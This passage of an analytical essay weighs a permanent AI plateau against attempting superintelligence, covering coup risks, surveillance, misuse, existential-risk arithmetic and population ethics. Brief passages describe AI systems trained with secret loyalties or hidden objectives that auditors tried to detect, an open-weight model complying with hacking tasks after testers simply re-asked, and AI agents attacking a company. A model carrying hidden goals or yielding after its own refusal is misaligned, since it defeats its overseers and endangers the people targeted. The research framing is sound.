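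A small group of soldiers can carry out a coup without controlling the whole army. In 1967, 60 soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, and only ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. These coups worked because the rest of the armed forces did not intervene. Mature democracies rarely have coups, largely because soldiers there are loyal to the constitution and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Robots that obeyed a single commander would not have this loyalty.

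### Which of these steps a plateau blocks

Davidson and colleagues say that all three routes require AI far beyond the systems of April 2025: AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons design and political strategy, with robots that can fully replace soldiers. The systems of late 2026 are closer to this than those of early 2025 were, so a plateau starting in late 2026 removes less of the risk than one starting when the report came out would have.

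| Step | What it needs | Effect of a plateau at the level of late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replace most soldiers | Robots that can fight without people | Blocks most of it, unless cheaper robots make up for limited AI |
| Pass a secret loyalty from one AI generation to the next | AI that develops new AI with little human oversight | Blocks most of it, since there are few new generations |
| Get far ahead of all rivals | AI research that speeds itself up | Blocks it |
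| Replace many officials | Agents that reliably do office work | Blocks only some of it |
| Watch citizens and punish opponents selectively | Cheap analysis of video, messages and records | Blocks almost none of it |

A plateau would most change how far ahead one group could get. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI research becomes fully automated, better software alone would bring as much progress as three years at the recent pace. If that happened, a company four months ahead of its rivals would be as far ahead as ChatGPT was of GPT-2, a much cruder model from about three years earlier. In a plateau, the leader can't advance any further and the others catch up.

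Secrecy could slow those trying to catch up. In Field's interviews, 17 of the 25 researchers expected companies or governments to keep the systems that are best at coding and research for internal use. But if those systems stop improving, keeping them secret becomes less valuable every year. The drawback of wider access is that criminals and terrorists catch up as well.

A plateau also makes secret loyalties easier to find. Davidson and colleagues describe an experiment in which auditors looked for a hidden objective that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. The auditors who could see the training data found it, and a team that could only talk to the model did not. Auditors could spend decades improving such methods while the systems they examined got no better at hiding anything.

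Another benefit of a plateau is that dictators would still die. Davidson and colleagues fear that a ruler with advanced AI could stay in power indefinitely by having it preserve and pursue his aims far into the future. Plateau-level systems probably couldn't run a state without people, and they couldn't stop a ruler from ageing. Successions would therefore remain dangerous for a regime.

The risks in the last two rows of the table don't require a coup. Governments often have legal powers they rarely use, because enforcing every rule would take too many inspectors and police officers. Cheap AI labour removes that limit, and a leader could then enforce the rules mainly against opponents. AI agents that replace electoral officials or tax inspectors won't leak an improper order to a newspaper unless someone designed them to. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies might also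 care less about keeping its citizens prosperous, as has happened in some countries that depend on oil revenue.

### What facial recognition has already done in China

There is direct evidence that AI much weaker than today's helps an authoritarian government. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) examined how local police in China used facial recognition. They collected news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. They also searched about three million government contracts for purchases from facial-recognition companies and found 28,023 contracts with police and other security bodies.

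When unrest in an area rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it normally varies, police purchases of the technology rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the following quarter. These areas might have been about to buy more anyway, for instance because their economies were growing quickly. Beraja and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only the variation in unrest due to local weather, which is unlikely to affect police budgets in any other way. The effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

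They then tested whether the purchases reduced protests. Weather that usually led to protests had less effect where the police already had more AI. AI bought by other public bodies made no such difference, which suggests that the police systems themselves were responsible.

The police also bought more high-resolution cameras, hired fewer new staff, and moved towards skilled desk jobs. This is a mild version of the mechanism behind AI-enabled coups, in which a government that needs fewer officers on the street depends on fewer people who might refuse an order.

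The companies benefited too. Within two years of a first contract from an area with high unrest, a company had produced about 49% more software, including products for ordinary businesses, and such contracts tripled the chance that it would start exporting. A plateau would probably not end this cycle, because most of the new products were modest improvements on existing technology, which companies can keep making after the underlying AI stops improving.

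The study covers only one technology in one country, and it measures local unrest, not whether the government would have fallen. Beraja and colleagues say they don't attribute China's political stability mainly to AI. But the systems they studied date from before 2020. If those already reduce unrest, a plateau starting now or later would not take this tool away from governments, and decades of falling prices would let poorer governments afford it too.

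### When enforcing a halt creates the danger

A deliberate halt adds a risk because somebody has to enforce it. Bostrom warns that a control apparatus strong enough to enforce a halt could push the world toward totalitarianism. The danger depends a good deal on how governments design the halt.

A national ban that exempts the armed forces may be the worst way to impose a plateau. AI work would move from companies into secret military projects, with less oversight and more interest in destructive uses. The officials in charge would then have exclusive access to the best systems, which Davidson and colleagues fear. A worldwide ban without exemptions would avoid this, but it would need inspectors with authority in every country. Bostrom expects that if governments enforce such a ban loosely, development will continue in secret or in the least cooperative states.

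Supporters of a halt can reply that inspectors would need to watch data centres, not ordinary people, which is closer to inspecting nuclear plants than to running a police state. Training a leading model takes huge buildings full of specialised chips, which use as much electricity as a town and are hard to hide. Bostrom himself describes a limited agreement of this kind, in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and inspectors check that the biggest AI centres are idle.

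This reply is good for a short halt but weaker for a long one. According to figures that Davidson and colleagues cite, the computation needed to reach a given level of performance has been falling about threefold each year. At that rate, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $4 million in five years and $17,000 in ten. Inspectors who started with a few dozen enormous sites would eventually have to check universities, small businesses and perhaps private homes.

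Governments could slow the fall in cost by banning research into better algorithms, as Yudkowsky and Soares propose. But then they would have to police what scientists study and publish, which is much more intrusive than counting chips. A permanent halt is therefore hard to maintain with only limited verification, unless progress in algorithms slows by itself.

Sharing control of the inspections among several countries could reduce the danger, as could having courts restrict inspectors to looking for large training runs. A milder option would be for the leading companies to slow down together without a new agency. But Kommersant points out that an agreement between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic might look like collusion and break American competition law, so even this would probably need the government's approval.

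If AI stalls for technical reasons, there is no ban to enforce, so no one has to search for secret laboratories and no government can exempt itself. Rulers would still have cameras and software that follows their instructions, but they wouldn't also gain a worldwide inspection system.

Whether a plateau is enforced or comes from a technical stall can matter as much as the estimates of extinction risk. In the opening example, with success worth 100 and extinction 0, a permanent plateau worth 40 was better than the gamble only if the chance of extinction exceeded 60%. If enforcing a halt carries a 10% chance of a lasting tyranny worth −100, the halt is worth only 26, and it is better than the gamble only if the chance of extinction exceeds 74%. For a plateau worth 40 that came from a technical stall, the threshold would still be 60%.

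## Misuse and other dangers that continue during a plateau

During a plateau, the best AI systems would stop becoming more capable, but AI could still become cheaper, spread to more people and be used more skillfully. Criminals and hostile governments could therefore do more harm with it each year. Defenders would get better too, and the AI capabilities they had to prepare for would stay the same. Nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and natural disasters would also remain threats, and people would have to face them without the help of better AI.

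### How a frozen capability spreads

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, found that the price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Across six tests and different levels of performance, the fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, though the fastest falls were recent and may not last. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites slower falls, including one of 3.2-fold a year on a mathematics competition. Even at that rate, a job that costs $1,000 today would cost about $3 in five years.

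Part of this fall in prices comes from new models that do the same work with less computation. If whatever stopped AI from becoming more capable also stopped it from becoming more efficient, prices would fall only as fast as chips got cheaper.

As computing gets cheaper, people can also do more with the same model. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex on hacking tasks. With a budget of two million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes), the model could handle tasks that take a person about 3.1 hours, and with ten million, tasks that take 10.5 hours. If prices fell 3.2-fold a year, then within a year and a half the larger budget would cost no more than the smaller one does now.

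Companies can monitor the people who use their models and ban the ones who misuse them. They lose that control with open-weight models, which anyone can download, change and run. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones, on average, since January. The forum post *How far behind are open models* argues that the real gap is almost twice what public tests show, which would make it nearly eight months.

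While the leading AI systems keep improving, their lead over open models gives defenders a few months with the newest systems before everyone has them. In a plateau, open models could close that gap for good within about a year. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best systems within a year. Open models could take longer to catch up if the companies behind them lost their funding. A government that enforced a halt might also ban new releases, but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

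The safeguards on open-weight models are weak. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that people with access to a model can often reverse the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. When the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers asked again a few times until it complied.

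Users also have a lot left to learn. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that AI models working alone often did better than novices working with them. A plateau would give people years to learn to use abilities the models already had.

### What defenders can do with the time

Defenders can use the same models as attackers. A software company can have AI find and fix flaws in its code before an attacker finds them. If the model never improves, it should find fewer new flaws each time it searches the same code. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) describes a later stage in which organisations use AI to fix the software they have bought, without waiting for the seller.

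Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's head, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic, Papadatos, replies that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

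Papadatos's argument is strong while AI keeps improving, because a hospital may finish preparing for one generation of attacks just as the next arrives. In a plateau the hospital has time to catch up, although it still needs money and staff. The balance between attack and defence also differs across biology, computer security and persuasion.

### Biological weapons

The main fear about AI and biology is that AI will help people with little training make a dangerous virus. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested part of this in a real laboratory. They gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025 without the usual safety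 filters.

Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

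The trial doesn't rule out that AI helps novices. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, but so few people did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The trial also doesn't show that the nine who finished could make a weapon, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the work. The models were more than a year behind those of late 2026.

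Novices gained much more from AI when they worked only on computers. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on biology tasks as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. A lack of practical skill probably held back the novices in the laboratory, where both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model.

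Experience with AI might help less than expected, since the people who used it most in the laboratory trial were not clearly better at growing cells. Practical difficulties do little to stop a trained biologist. During a plateau, governments could require companies that sell custom DNA to check what their customers are buying, and could stockpile vaccines and protective equipment. These measures would work whether or not an attacker used AI, and protective equipment would also help against natural epidemics.

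### Cyberattacks

In 2026 AISI tested two open-weight models on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated company networks. GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. In a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released less than seven months earlier. In 2025 AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months between open-weight and closed models.

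The open models were also much cheaper. On tasks that both models always solved, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. But AISI's simulated networks had no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so the results can't show how often such an attack would succeed against a well-protected company.

Security updates are a particular problem for defenders because an update that fixes a flaw also shows attackers where to look for it. Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model 18 recent updates to the Firefox browser, and it built working attacks from eight. It did the same with eight of 21 updates to the core of Windows. According to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026), the slowest of the Windows attacks took about 5.7 hours to build. Most real attacks already use known flaws that companies have not yet fixed. Companies are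 slow to install updates because staff have to test each one and often have to shut systems down to install it.

By October 2026, an open-weight model could do similar work. Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks on six releases before users received the updates, for about $1,000 each.

Criminals are also quick to exploit newly disclosed software flaws. Digital Today, a South Korean news site, reports that attackers exploited a flaw in the program Langflow 20 hours after its disclosure, and one in Marimo less than ten hours after. This speed doesn't prove that they used AI. Attackers rarely explain their methods, so records of real attacks are a poor guide to how much AI has helped them.

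A long plateau should eventually help defenders more in software than in biology, because a company can send a patch to millions of machines at almost no cost. The first few years could still be worse than the present, while attackers have the models and many organisations haven't yet learned to update within hours. Some old equipment will never get an update.

### Persuasion and fraud

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. AI shifted people's views on British policy questions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did, although the debaters included four world champions and had helped choose the questions. It beat professional fundraisers by 5.9 points.

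In the last experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for a conversation with a professional fundraiser.

AI seems to have won mainly by providing more information. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. False claims worked about as well as true ones. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which the amount of factual detail also mattered more than model size.

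A plateau would do little to limit AI persuasion, because existing models write quickly enough to beat experts at it and will become cheaper to run. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that covert influence operations already use AI to converse with members of the public.

Most of the effect wore off, however. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. The participants had also agreed to take part, and the political conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Few voters would give a stranger's chatbot that much attention, so the experiments can't show that AI could decide an election.

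They don't measure fraud either, since the charity was real and the money came from the researchers. Official figures for fraud losses depend on what victims report, and a victim often can't tell whether a person or a machine wrote the messages. A rise in reported losses could come from AI, more online payments or better reporting.

Fraud and most cyberattacks make a world where AI has plateaued poorer and less trusting, but they are very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe. A deliberately released disease could more plausibly cause one. The evidence on biological misuse therefore matters most when comparing the risks of a plateau with those of superintelligence, even though AI's effect is easiest to measure in persuasion.

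### How small yearly dangers add up

If h is the chance of an existential catastrophe in any one year, the chance of surviving that year is 1 − h. Surviving T years means surviving each of them in turn, so the chance of a catastrophe at some point during those years is

1 − (1 − h)^T

| Yearly danger | Over 30 years | Over a century | Over a millennium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | 0.3% | 1% | 9.5% |
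| 0.1% | 3% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 26% | 63% | More than 99.9% |

A danger that hardly matters during a thirty-year pause can therefore be decisive in a plateau that lasts a thousand years.

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, cites two estimates of the total risk. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a median of 19% for human extinction by then. A 20% risk over a century is about 0.22% a year. These totals include AI, so a plateau should lower them. If advanced AI accounted for half the risk, about 0.11% a year would remain, close to the 0.1% the Stern Review assumed.

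Natural disasters probably add little to the risk of human extinction. Humans have existed for roughly 300,000 years. If natural disasters had a one in 100,000 chance of wiping out humanity each year, it would have had only about a 5% chance of lasting that long. The risk is therefore probably lower than that, or less than 0.1% a century. This argument isn't conclusive, because humans could only observe a history in which they survived.

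History provides much less evidence about the risk of nuclear war. If the yearly chance of one had been 1% since 1945, the world would still have had about a 45% chance of avoiding it until now. But a nuclear war would probably leave survivors, so the yearly chance of one causing extinction must be lower than the chance of the war itself.

Engineered diseases are the hardest danger to estimate, because the technology is new and biologists would keep improving it during an AI plateau. If they carried a 0.1% yearly chance of catastrophe without help from AI, the chance over a century would be 9.5%. If AI multiplied the yearly chance by 1.4, the central estimate from the laboratory trial, the chance over a century would rise to 13%. At 2.62, the top of the trial's range, it would rise to 23%. These figures are only a rough illustration, since succeeding at a laboratory task is very different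 from carrying out an attack.

Uncertainty about the yearly risk also affects the long-run figures. If the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%, the average is about 0.5%, and a world with exactly that risk would have less than a 1% chance of lasting a thousand years. The actual chance is about 45%, because the world would probably survive if the lower figure were right. Long-run estimates should therefore average the chances of survival, not the yearly risks.

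### Why standing still might be more dangerous

The argument so far assumes that the yearly danger stays the same however long the plateau lasts. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) argues that technological progress can reduce it. Humanity may be living through a "time of perils", in which people can already destroy civilisation but don't yet have the technology or wealth to protect it. If so, moving through this period faster leaves less time for a catastrophe to happen.

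In their simplest model, the yearly danger δ depends only on the level of technology, A. Nuclear weapons raise it, for example, and vaccines lower it. The total danger X is the danger at each level multiplied by the time people spend there, added up over all levels:

X = ∫ δ(A) × (dt/dA) dA

Here dt/dA is the time it takes to advance by one unit of technology. The chance of surviving forever is e^(−X), so a larger X means a smaller chance.

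Suppose humanity faces a 0.1% annual risk of catastrophe for a century, then 0.3% for a century, and is safe after that. X, the sum of the annual risks, is 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4, which gives a 67% chance of survival. If progress were twice as fast, each stage would last fifty years, X would be 0.2 and the chance of survival would rise to 82%. The annual risk would reach 0.3% sooner, but the dangerous period would also end sooner. If technology instead stopped permanently at today's level, X would reach 0.4 after four hundred years and keep growing, which in this model makes eventual catastrophe certain.

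Growing wealth is a second way to reduce the danger. As in Jones's models, richer people have more to lose, so they should be willing to spend a larger share of their income on safety. Danger would then rise at first and fall later, as some kinds of pollution have done in countries that grew rich. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar curve in economics.

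### What the argument assumes

The argument is strongest for state risk, the risk of remaining in a dangerous condition. It is weaker if the main danger comes from making new discoveries, as in the transition to superintelligence. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also study that case. Speed does not directly change the total risk if each discovery carries the same risk however quickly people reach it, but faster progress can increase the total if rushing makes discoveries more dangerous.

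For example, let v be the speed of progress, with today's speed equal to 1. Suppose that the background danger is 0.1% a year and that new discoveries add 0.4% × v² a year. An advance that takes one year at today's speed takes 1/v years at speed v, so its total danger is

0.1%/v + 0.4% × v

The total risk is 0.5% at today's speed, 0.4% at half speed and about 1% at a tenth of today's speed. Half speed is the safest, and the total grows without limit as progress approaches a stop. Trammell and Aschenbrenner, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), conclude that the safest growth rate stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. Their model can therefore support a slowdown, but not a permanent halt to all technology.

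Trammell and Aschenbrenner's claim is about a "sector-neutral acceleration", in which every field speeds up together, whereas an AI plateau would halt only one technology. If vaccines, disease monitoring and clean energy kept improving, the yearly risk of catastrophe could still fall. The economy could also keep growing, so people could still become rich enough to spend more on safety. The model counts against an AI plateau only if further AI progress would have done more to protect people than to endanger them.

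The result also depends on how governments respond. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, safety policy improves over time, whatever happens to technology. Humanity then has a chance of surviving forever if technology advances slowly, but that chance falls to zero if technology advances too fast for policy to keep up. Anyone who thinks governments learn slowly, and mostly from experience, has a good reason to want a plateau.

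Critics doubt that governments would respond as well as the wealth argument requires. A comment on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum post about Aschenbrenner's 2020 version of the paper, quotes an objection by the researcher Carl Shulman. The model treats safety policy as a single decision in which humanity weighs consumption against danger, but real governments compete. A country that accepts more danger for a military advantage puts everyone else at risk.

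Another reader, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, thinks the argument probably fails if the worst danger still lies ahead. Humanity might be at the start of a very large rise in risk, and moving through it faster would be a mistake if people could use the time to find a safer way forward. Aschenbrenner warned in the 2020 paper that catastrophe may be unavoidable if economic growth adds a lot of danger and safety research quickly becomes less productive.

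### Whether the danger ever ends

Thorstad questions whether a time of perils exists. If it doesn't, humanity will face roughly the same danger in every future century, with or without better technology. At a 20% risk per century, it can expect to survive four more complete centuries on average (0.8/0.2). Removing all the danger from the present century would raise that to five, and the gain would also be one century at any other constant level of risk.

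According to *Summary*, a forum post about Thorstad's later work, he finds the usual arguments for a time of perils unconvincing. One argument is that humanity's wisdom will catch up with its power, but he thinks nobody has stated it precisely enough to show that the danger will become extremely low. He also rejects the wealth argument in Aschenbrenner's original model, where danger grows with consumption, because he thinks the danger comes mainly from technology. People therefore can't escape it just by consuming less and spending more on safety, in his view.

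If he is right, a permanent plateau would not mean giving up billions of years of safety. But a catastrophe during the transition would also be a smaller loss, since it would cut short a future that would probably have been brief.

Supporters of the time of perils hypothesis can reply that even a small chance of lasting safety matters. If there is a 1% chance that the danger will fall to one in a million per century, that chance adds about 10,000 centuries to humanity's expected future, far more than Thorstad's four. This reply depends on a small chance of an enormous gain, so anyone who distrusts such reasoning will reject it.

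The two positions lead to very different conclusions about a permanent plateau. The table shows how long a plateau with a constant 0.1% annual risk of catastrophe can last before its total risk exceeds that of attempting the transition now, including any danger that remains afterwards.

| Risk of the transition | Later danger falls to zero | Later danger falls by half | Later danger stays the same |
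| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 105 years | 211 years | Never exceeds it |
| 18% | 198 years | 397 years | Never exceeds it |
| 50% | 693 years | 1,385 years | Never exceeds it |

The second column fits the time of perils, and the last fits Thorstad's doubts. On his view, attempting the transition adds a large danger and removes none of the old ones, so a plateau is always safer. If superintelligence would end the other dangers, a plateau is safer for a century or more and riskier after that.

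These times also depend on what people do during the plateau. If better vaccines, safer laboratories and arms control cut the yearly risk by 2% every year, the total risk would never exceed about 5%, and the plateau would remain safer than a transition with a 10% risk. If cheaper biotechnology and wider misuse of AI instead raised the yearly risk by 2% every year, the plateau would become riskier than that transition after about 57 years, assuming a successful transition would have ended the danger.

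## How the verdict depends on whose lives count

The easiest way to see how much depends on whose lives count is to hold the facts fixed and change only the ethics.

Suppose people alive today have 45 years left on average in a plateau world, a little more than in Bostrom's simplest model because existing AI has improved medicine. An attempt at superintelligence carries either a 10% or a 30% chance of killing everyone at once. Success gives people an average of 60 more years in the modest case and 1,400 in the ambitious case.

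### People alive today

In the modest case, the attempt gives living people an average of 54 years if the risk of catastrophe is 10% and 42 years if it is 30%. The plateau gives them 45 years, so the attempt is better for them only if the risk is below 25%. In the ambitious case, the attempt gives them 1,260 years at a 10% risk and 980 years at a 30% risk, and it is better for them as long as the risk is below about 97%.

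Caution makes little difference. Across Bostrom's formulas for it, the flipping point ranges from 17% to 22% in the modest case and from 89% to 95% in the ambitious one, so none of the four verdicts changes. He also tests a formula that limits how much a life can be worth. If no life, however long, can be worth more than 250 years at full value, the flipping points are 23% and 83%.

Impatience affects the verdict more. If people discount later years of their lives by 3% a year, the plateau becomes the better option once the risk of catastrophe exceeds 11% in the modest case and 41% in the ambitious one. At 5%, the highest rate Bostrom considers, these thresholds fall to 8% and 30%. The plateau is then better at both risk levels in the modest case, and the two options are almost tied in the ambitious case if the risk is 30%.

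### Everyone who might ever live

On the total view, the length of humanity's future matters far more than the length of any one life. Greaves and Ord, in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, suggest a million years as a conservative estimate of humanity's expected lifespan, since the average mammal species lasts one to two million. Suppose a successful transition gives humanity that long, the population stays at eight billion, and lives are equally good with or without a plateau. A permanent plateau with a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction would last a thousand years on average.

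The attempt is then worth 900,000 years of human history at a 10% risk and 700,000 at a 30% risk, compared with 1,000 for the permanent plateau. On the total view, people should make the attempt in either case. It doesn't matter whether success lets each person live 60 years or 1,400, because in a population of fixed size fewer births offset longer lives.

If waiting thirty years would halve the risk, waiting would be best on the total view. It would be worth about 922,000 years if the risk starts at 10% and 825,000 if it starts at 30%, even after allowing for a 3% chance of some other disaster during the wait. But many people alive today would die during those years. In the ambitious case, waiting cuts the average remaining life of people alive today from 1,260 years to about 1,020 if the risk starts at 10%, and from 980 to about 910 if it starts at 30%, so they would do better if the attempt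 went ahead at once.

These results assume that success ends the other dangers. If the 0.1% yearly risk continued afterwards, the attempt would be worth only 900 or 700 years, and the permanent plateau would be better on the total view too.

The best-known objection to the total view is Parfit's "Repugnant Conclusion". Greaves's *Population axiology* explains that the total view implies that for any world, there is a better one in which nobody's life is more than barely worth living. For example, a trillion people with a well-being of 1 each have a higher total than ten billion people with a well-being of 90 each, which is 900 billion. A crowded, dreary future in which AI succeeds could therefore count as better than a wonderful plateau. Defenders reply that people have poor intuitions about very large numbers. Philosophers have also proved that any theory that avoids this conclusion has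 some other implication that most people find hard to accept.

### Whether it is good to create happy people

The philosopher Jan Narveson rejected the total view, writing, "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Greaves states the idea as a principle of neutrality, under which adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse if everyone else's well-being stays the same.

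The two main person-affecting views are presentism, which counts only people who are alive or have already lived when the decision is made, and necessitarianism, which counts only people who will exist whatever is decided. They give almost the same answer here because launching superintelligence would change when people meet and have children. Hardly anyone born much later would exist in every outcome, and none of them would exist if the attempt killed everyone. Both views therefore give the verdicts already reached for people alive today.

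Neutrality has trouble comparing the lives that later generations might have. Suppose a child might never exist, or might exist with a well-being of either 50 or 80. If adding the child at either level is exactly as good as not adding them, the two lives must be equally good additions, although the second is clearly better for the child. By the same reasoning, a plateau that gave later generations hard lives would be no worse than a success that gave different people excellent ones. A defender of neutrality can reply that adding a life may be neither better nor worse than not adding it without being exactly as good. That avoids the contradiction but leaves many choices about the future without an answer.

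Many people who agree with Narveson still think it is bad to create someone whose life will be miserable. Philosophers call this combination the Asymmetry, and it can change the verdict. Suppose that one year of life in every thousand is as bad as an ordinary year is good. Happy lives in later generations add nothing on this view, so only the bad years in those generations count. There would be about 1,000 of them for every person now alive if the attempt succeeds, but only one in a plateau. In the modest case, this makes the plateau better even at a 10% risk. In the ambitious case, the attempt is still better at both risks, because living people gain so much. If superintelligence would abolish misery, later generations would no longer count against the attempt.

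### Lives that fall below a critical level

Some philosophers keep the total view's arithmetic but require a life to be better than barely worth living before it adds value. The value of a population is then

V = n × (w − α)

where n is the number of people, w is their average well-being and α is the critical level.

Suppose everyone in the future has a well-being of 50. If the critical level is 20, each life adds 30 and the verdicts are the same as on the total view. If the critical level is 60, each life subtracts 10. A million years of history after a success would then be a thousand times worse than a thousand years of plateau, so the plateau would be better, though immediate extinction would be better than either.

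Greaves notes that choosing a critical level poses a dilemma, because a low one leads to something close to the Repugnant Conclusion and a high one implies that creating miserable people can be better than creating happy ones. For example, with a critical level of 60, adding a hundred people at a welfare level of 50 makes the world worse by 1,000, but adding ten people at −30 makes it worse by only 900.

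### Discounting the future and limiting its value

Another way to give the long-term future less weight is to discount it. If each year counts for 1% less than the one before, the plateau's average of a thousand years is worth about 91 years at full value, and the million years after a success are worth about 100. The attempt is then worth 90 at a 10% risk and 70 at a 30% risk, so the plateau is worth more in both cases, though only very slightly at 10%.

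This discounts well-being itself, whereas the Stern Review discounted for the chance that humanity might not survive to enjoy a benefit. The example already includes that chance, so discounting for it again would count it twice. Discounting well-being is harder to defend. At 1% a year, someone's pain in 2200 matters less than a fifth as much as the same pain today, just because it comes later.

A discount rate could still outweigh the gains from settling other planets. Settlers can't travel faster than light, so the space they can reach grows at most with the cube of time, while the weight given to each year falls exponentially. Bostrom estimates that it would take billions of years to reach 1% of the resources a civilisation could eventually use.

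Variable value theories put an upper limit on a population's value. The article *Population Ethics* describes them as close to the total view for small populations and to the average view, on which only average well-being matters, for large ones. If a thousand years of plateau achieved 95% of the limit, no risk of catastrophe above 5% would be worth taking. If it achieved only half, a risk of up to 50% could be acceptable.

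A proof supports the earlier objection that huge ancient or alien populations would make such a limit irrelevant. In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas (2020) show that if a large enough population lies beyond people's influence, many of these theories support much the same choices as theories that simply add up value.

People can also care about humanity's future without adding up lives. The philosopher Robert Adams thinks people owe loyalty to the human future as a vast shared project that includes science, art, traditions and the hope of a more just society. Extinction would end that project. A plateau would slow some of it, especially science, but people could continue the rest, so this view probably favours a comfortable plateau over even a 10% risk. Bostrom quotes Adams to argue against existential catastrophes in general, and he counts permanent plateaus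 among them.

### The verdicts compared

The table compares the attempt with a permanent plateau, except in the row on a thirty-year plateau.

| View | If the risk is 10% | If the risk is 30% | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only people alive today count | Attempt | Plateau in the modest case, attempt in the ambitious one | The verdict flips at 25% in the modest case and 97% in the ambitious one. |
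| The same, with caution | Attempt | Plateau in the modest case, attempt in the ambitious one | Extra years lose some value, but not enough to change any verdict. |
| The same, with later years discounted by 5% | Plateau in the modest case, attempt in the ambitious one | Plateau, but only just in the ambitious case | Impatient people gain little from centuries of extra life. |
| Total view, permanent plateau | Attempt | Attempt | A success brings hundreds of times more life, even after allowing for the risk. |
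| Total view, thirty-year plateau | Plateau | Plateau | A safer transition is worth far more than thirty years. |
| Creating happy people is neutral | Attempt | Plateau in the modest case, attempt in the ambitious one | Later generations drop out, leaving only people alive today. |
| The same, but creating miserable people is bad | Plateau in the modest case, attempt in the ambitious one | Plateau in the modest case, attempt in the ambitious one | A longer future contains more misery, which happy lives cannot offset. |
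| Critical-level view | Attempt if future lives are above the level, plateau if below | The same | More lives are good only if each is good enough. |
| Future well-being discounted by 1% | Plateau, but only just | Plateau | Almost all the value lies in the next few centuries. |
| The value of a population has a limit | Plateau | Plateau | A thousand years of plateau achieves 95% of the possible value. |
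| Loyalty to the human project | Probably plateau | Plateau | A plateau lets people continue most of the project. |

A permanent plateau does better in this table than the total view alone would suggest, but it does badly wherever success brings very long lives and people want them.

### Digital minds

Every life in the example so far has been human. Superintelligence might also make it possible to create digital minds, which are conscious beings that run on computers, either copies of human brains or something new. On Bostrom's estimates, the universe has room for far more digital minds than biological humans, so if each matters as much as a person, together they would matter more than everyone else.

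A plateau would probably prevent people from creating digital minds in large numbers. Whether this is a loss depends on whether those minds would have any experiences and, if so, what their lives would be like. Bostrom describes a rich and highly capable future in which machines that aren't conscious have replaced people, so nobody is there to enjoy it. Even a modest plateau would be better than that, because there would still be many people to enjoy it.

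In "Sharing the World with Digital Minds" (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom give the strongest case that a plateau would lose something valuable. They argue that some digital minds could be "super-beneficiaries", which get far more well-being than humans from the same resources. Such minds might need less energy, think much faster, copy themselves quickly and enjoy pleasures that don't fade with repetition.

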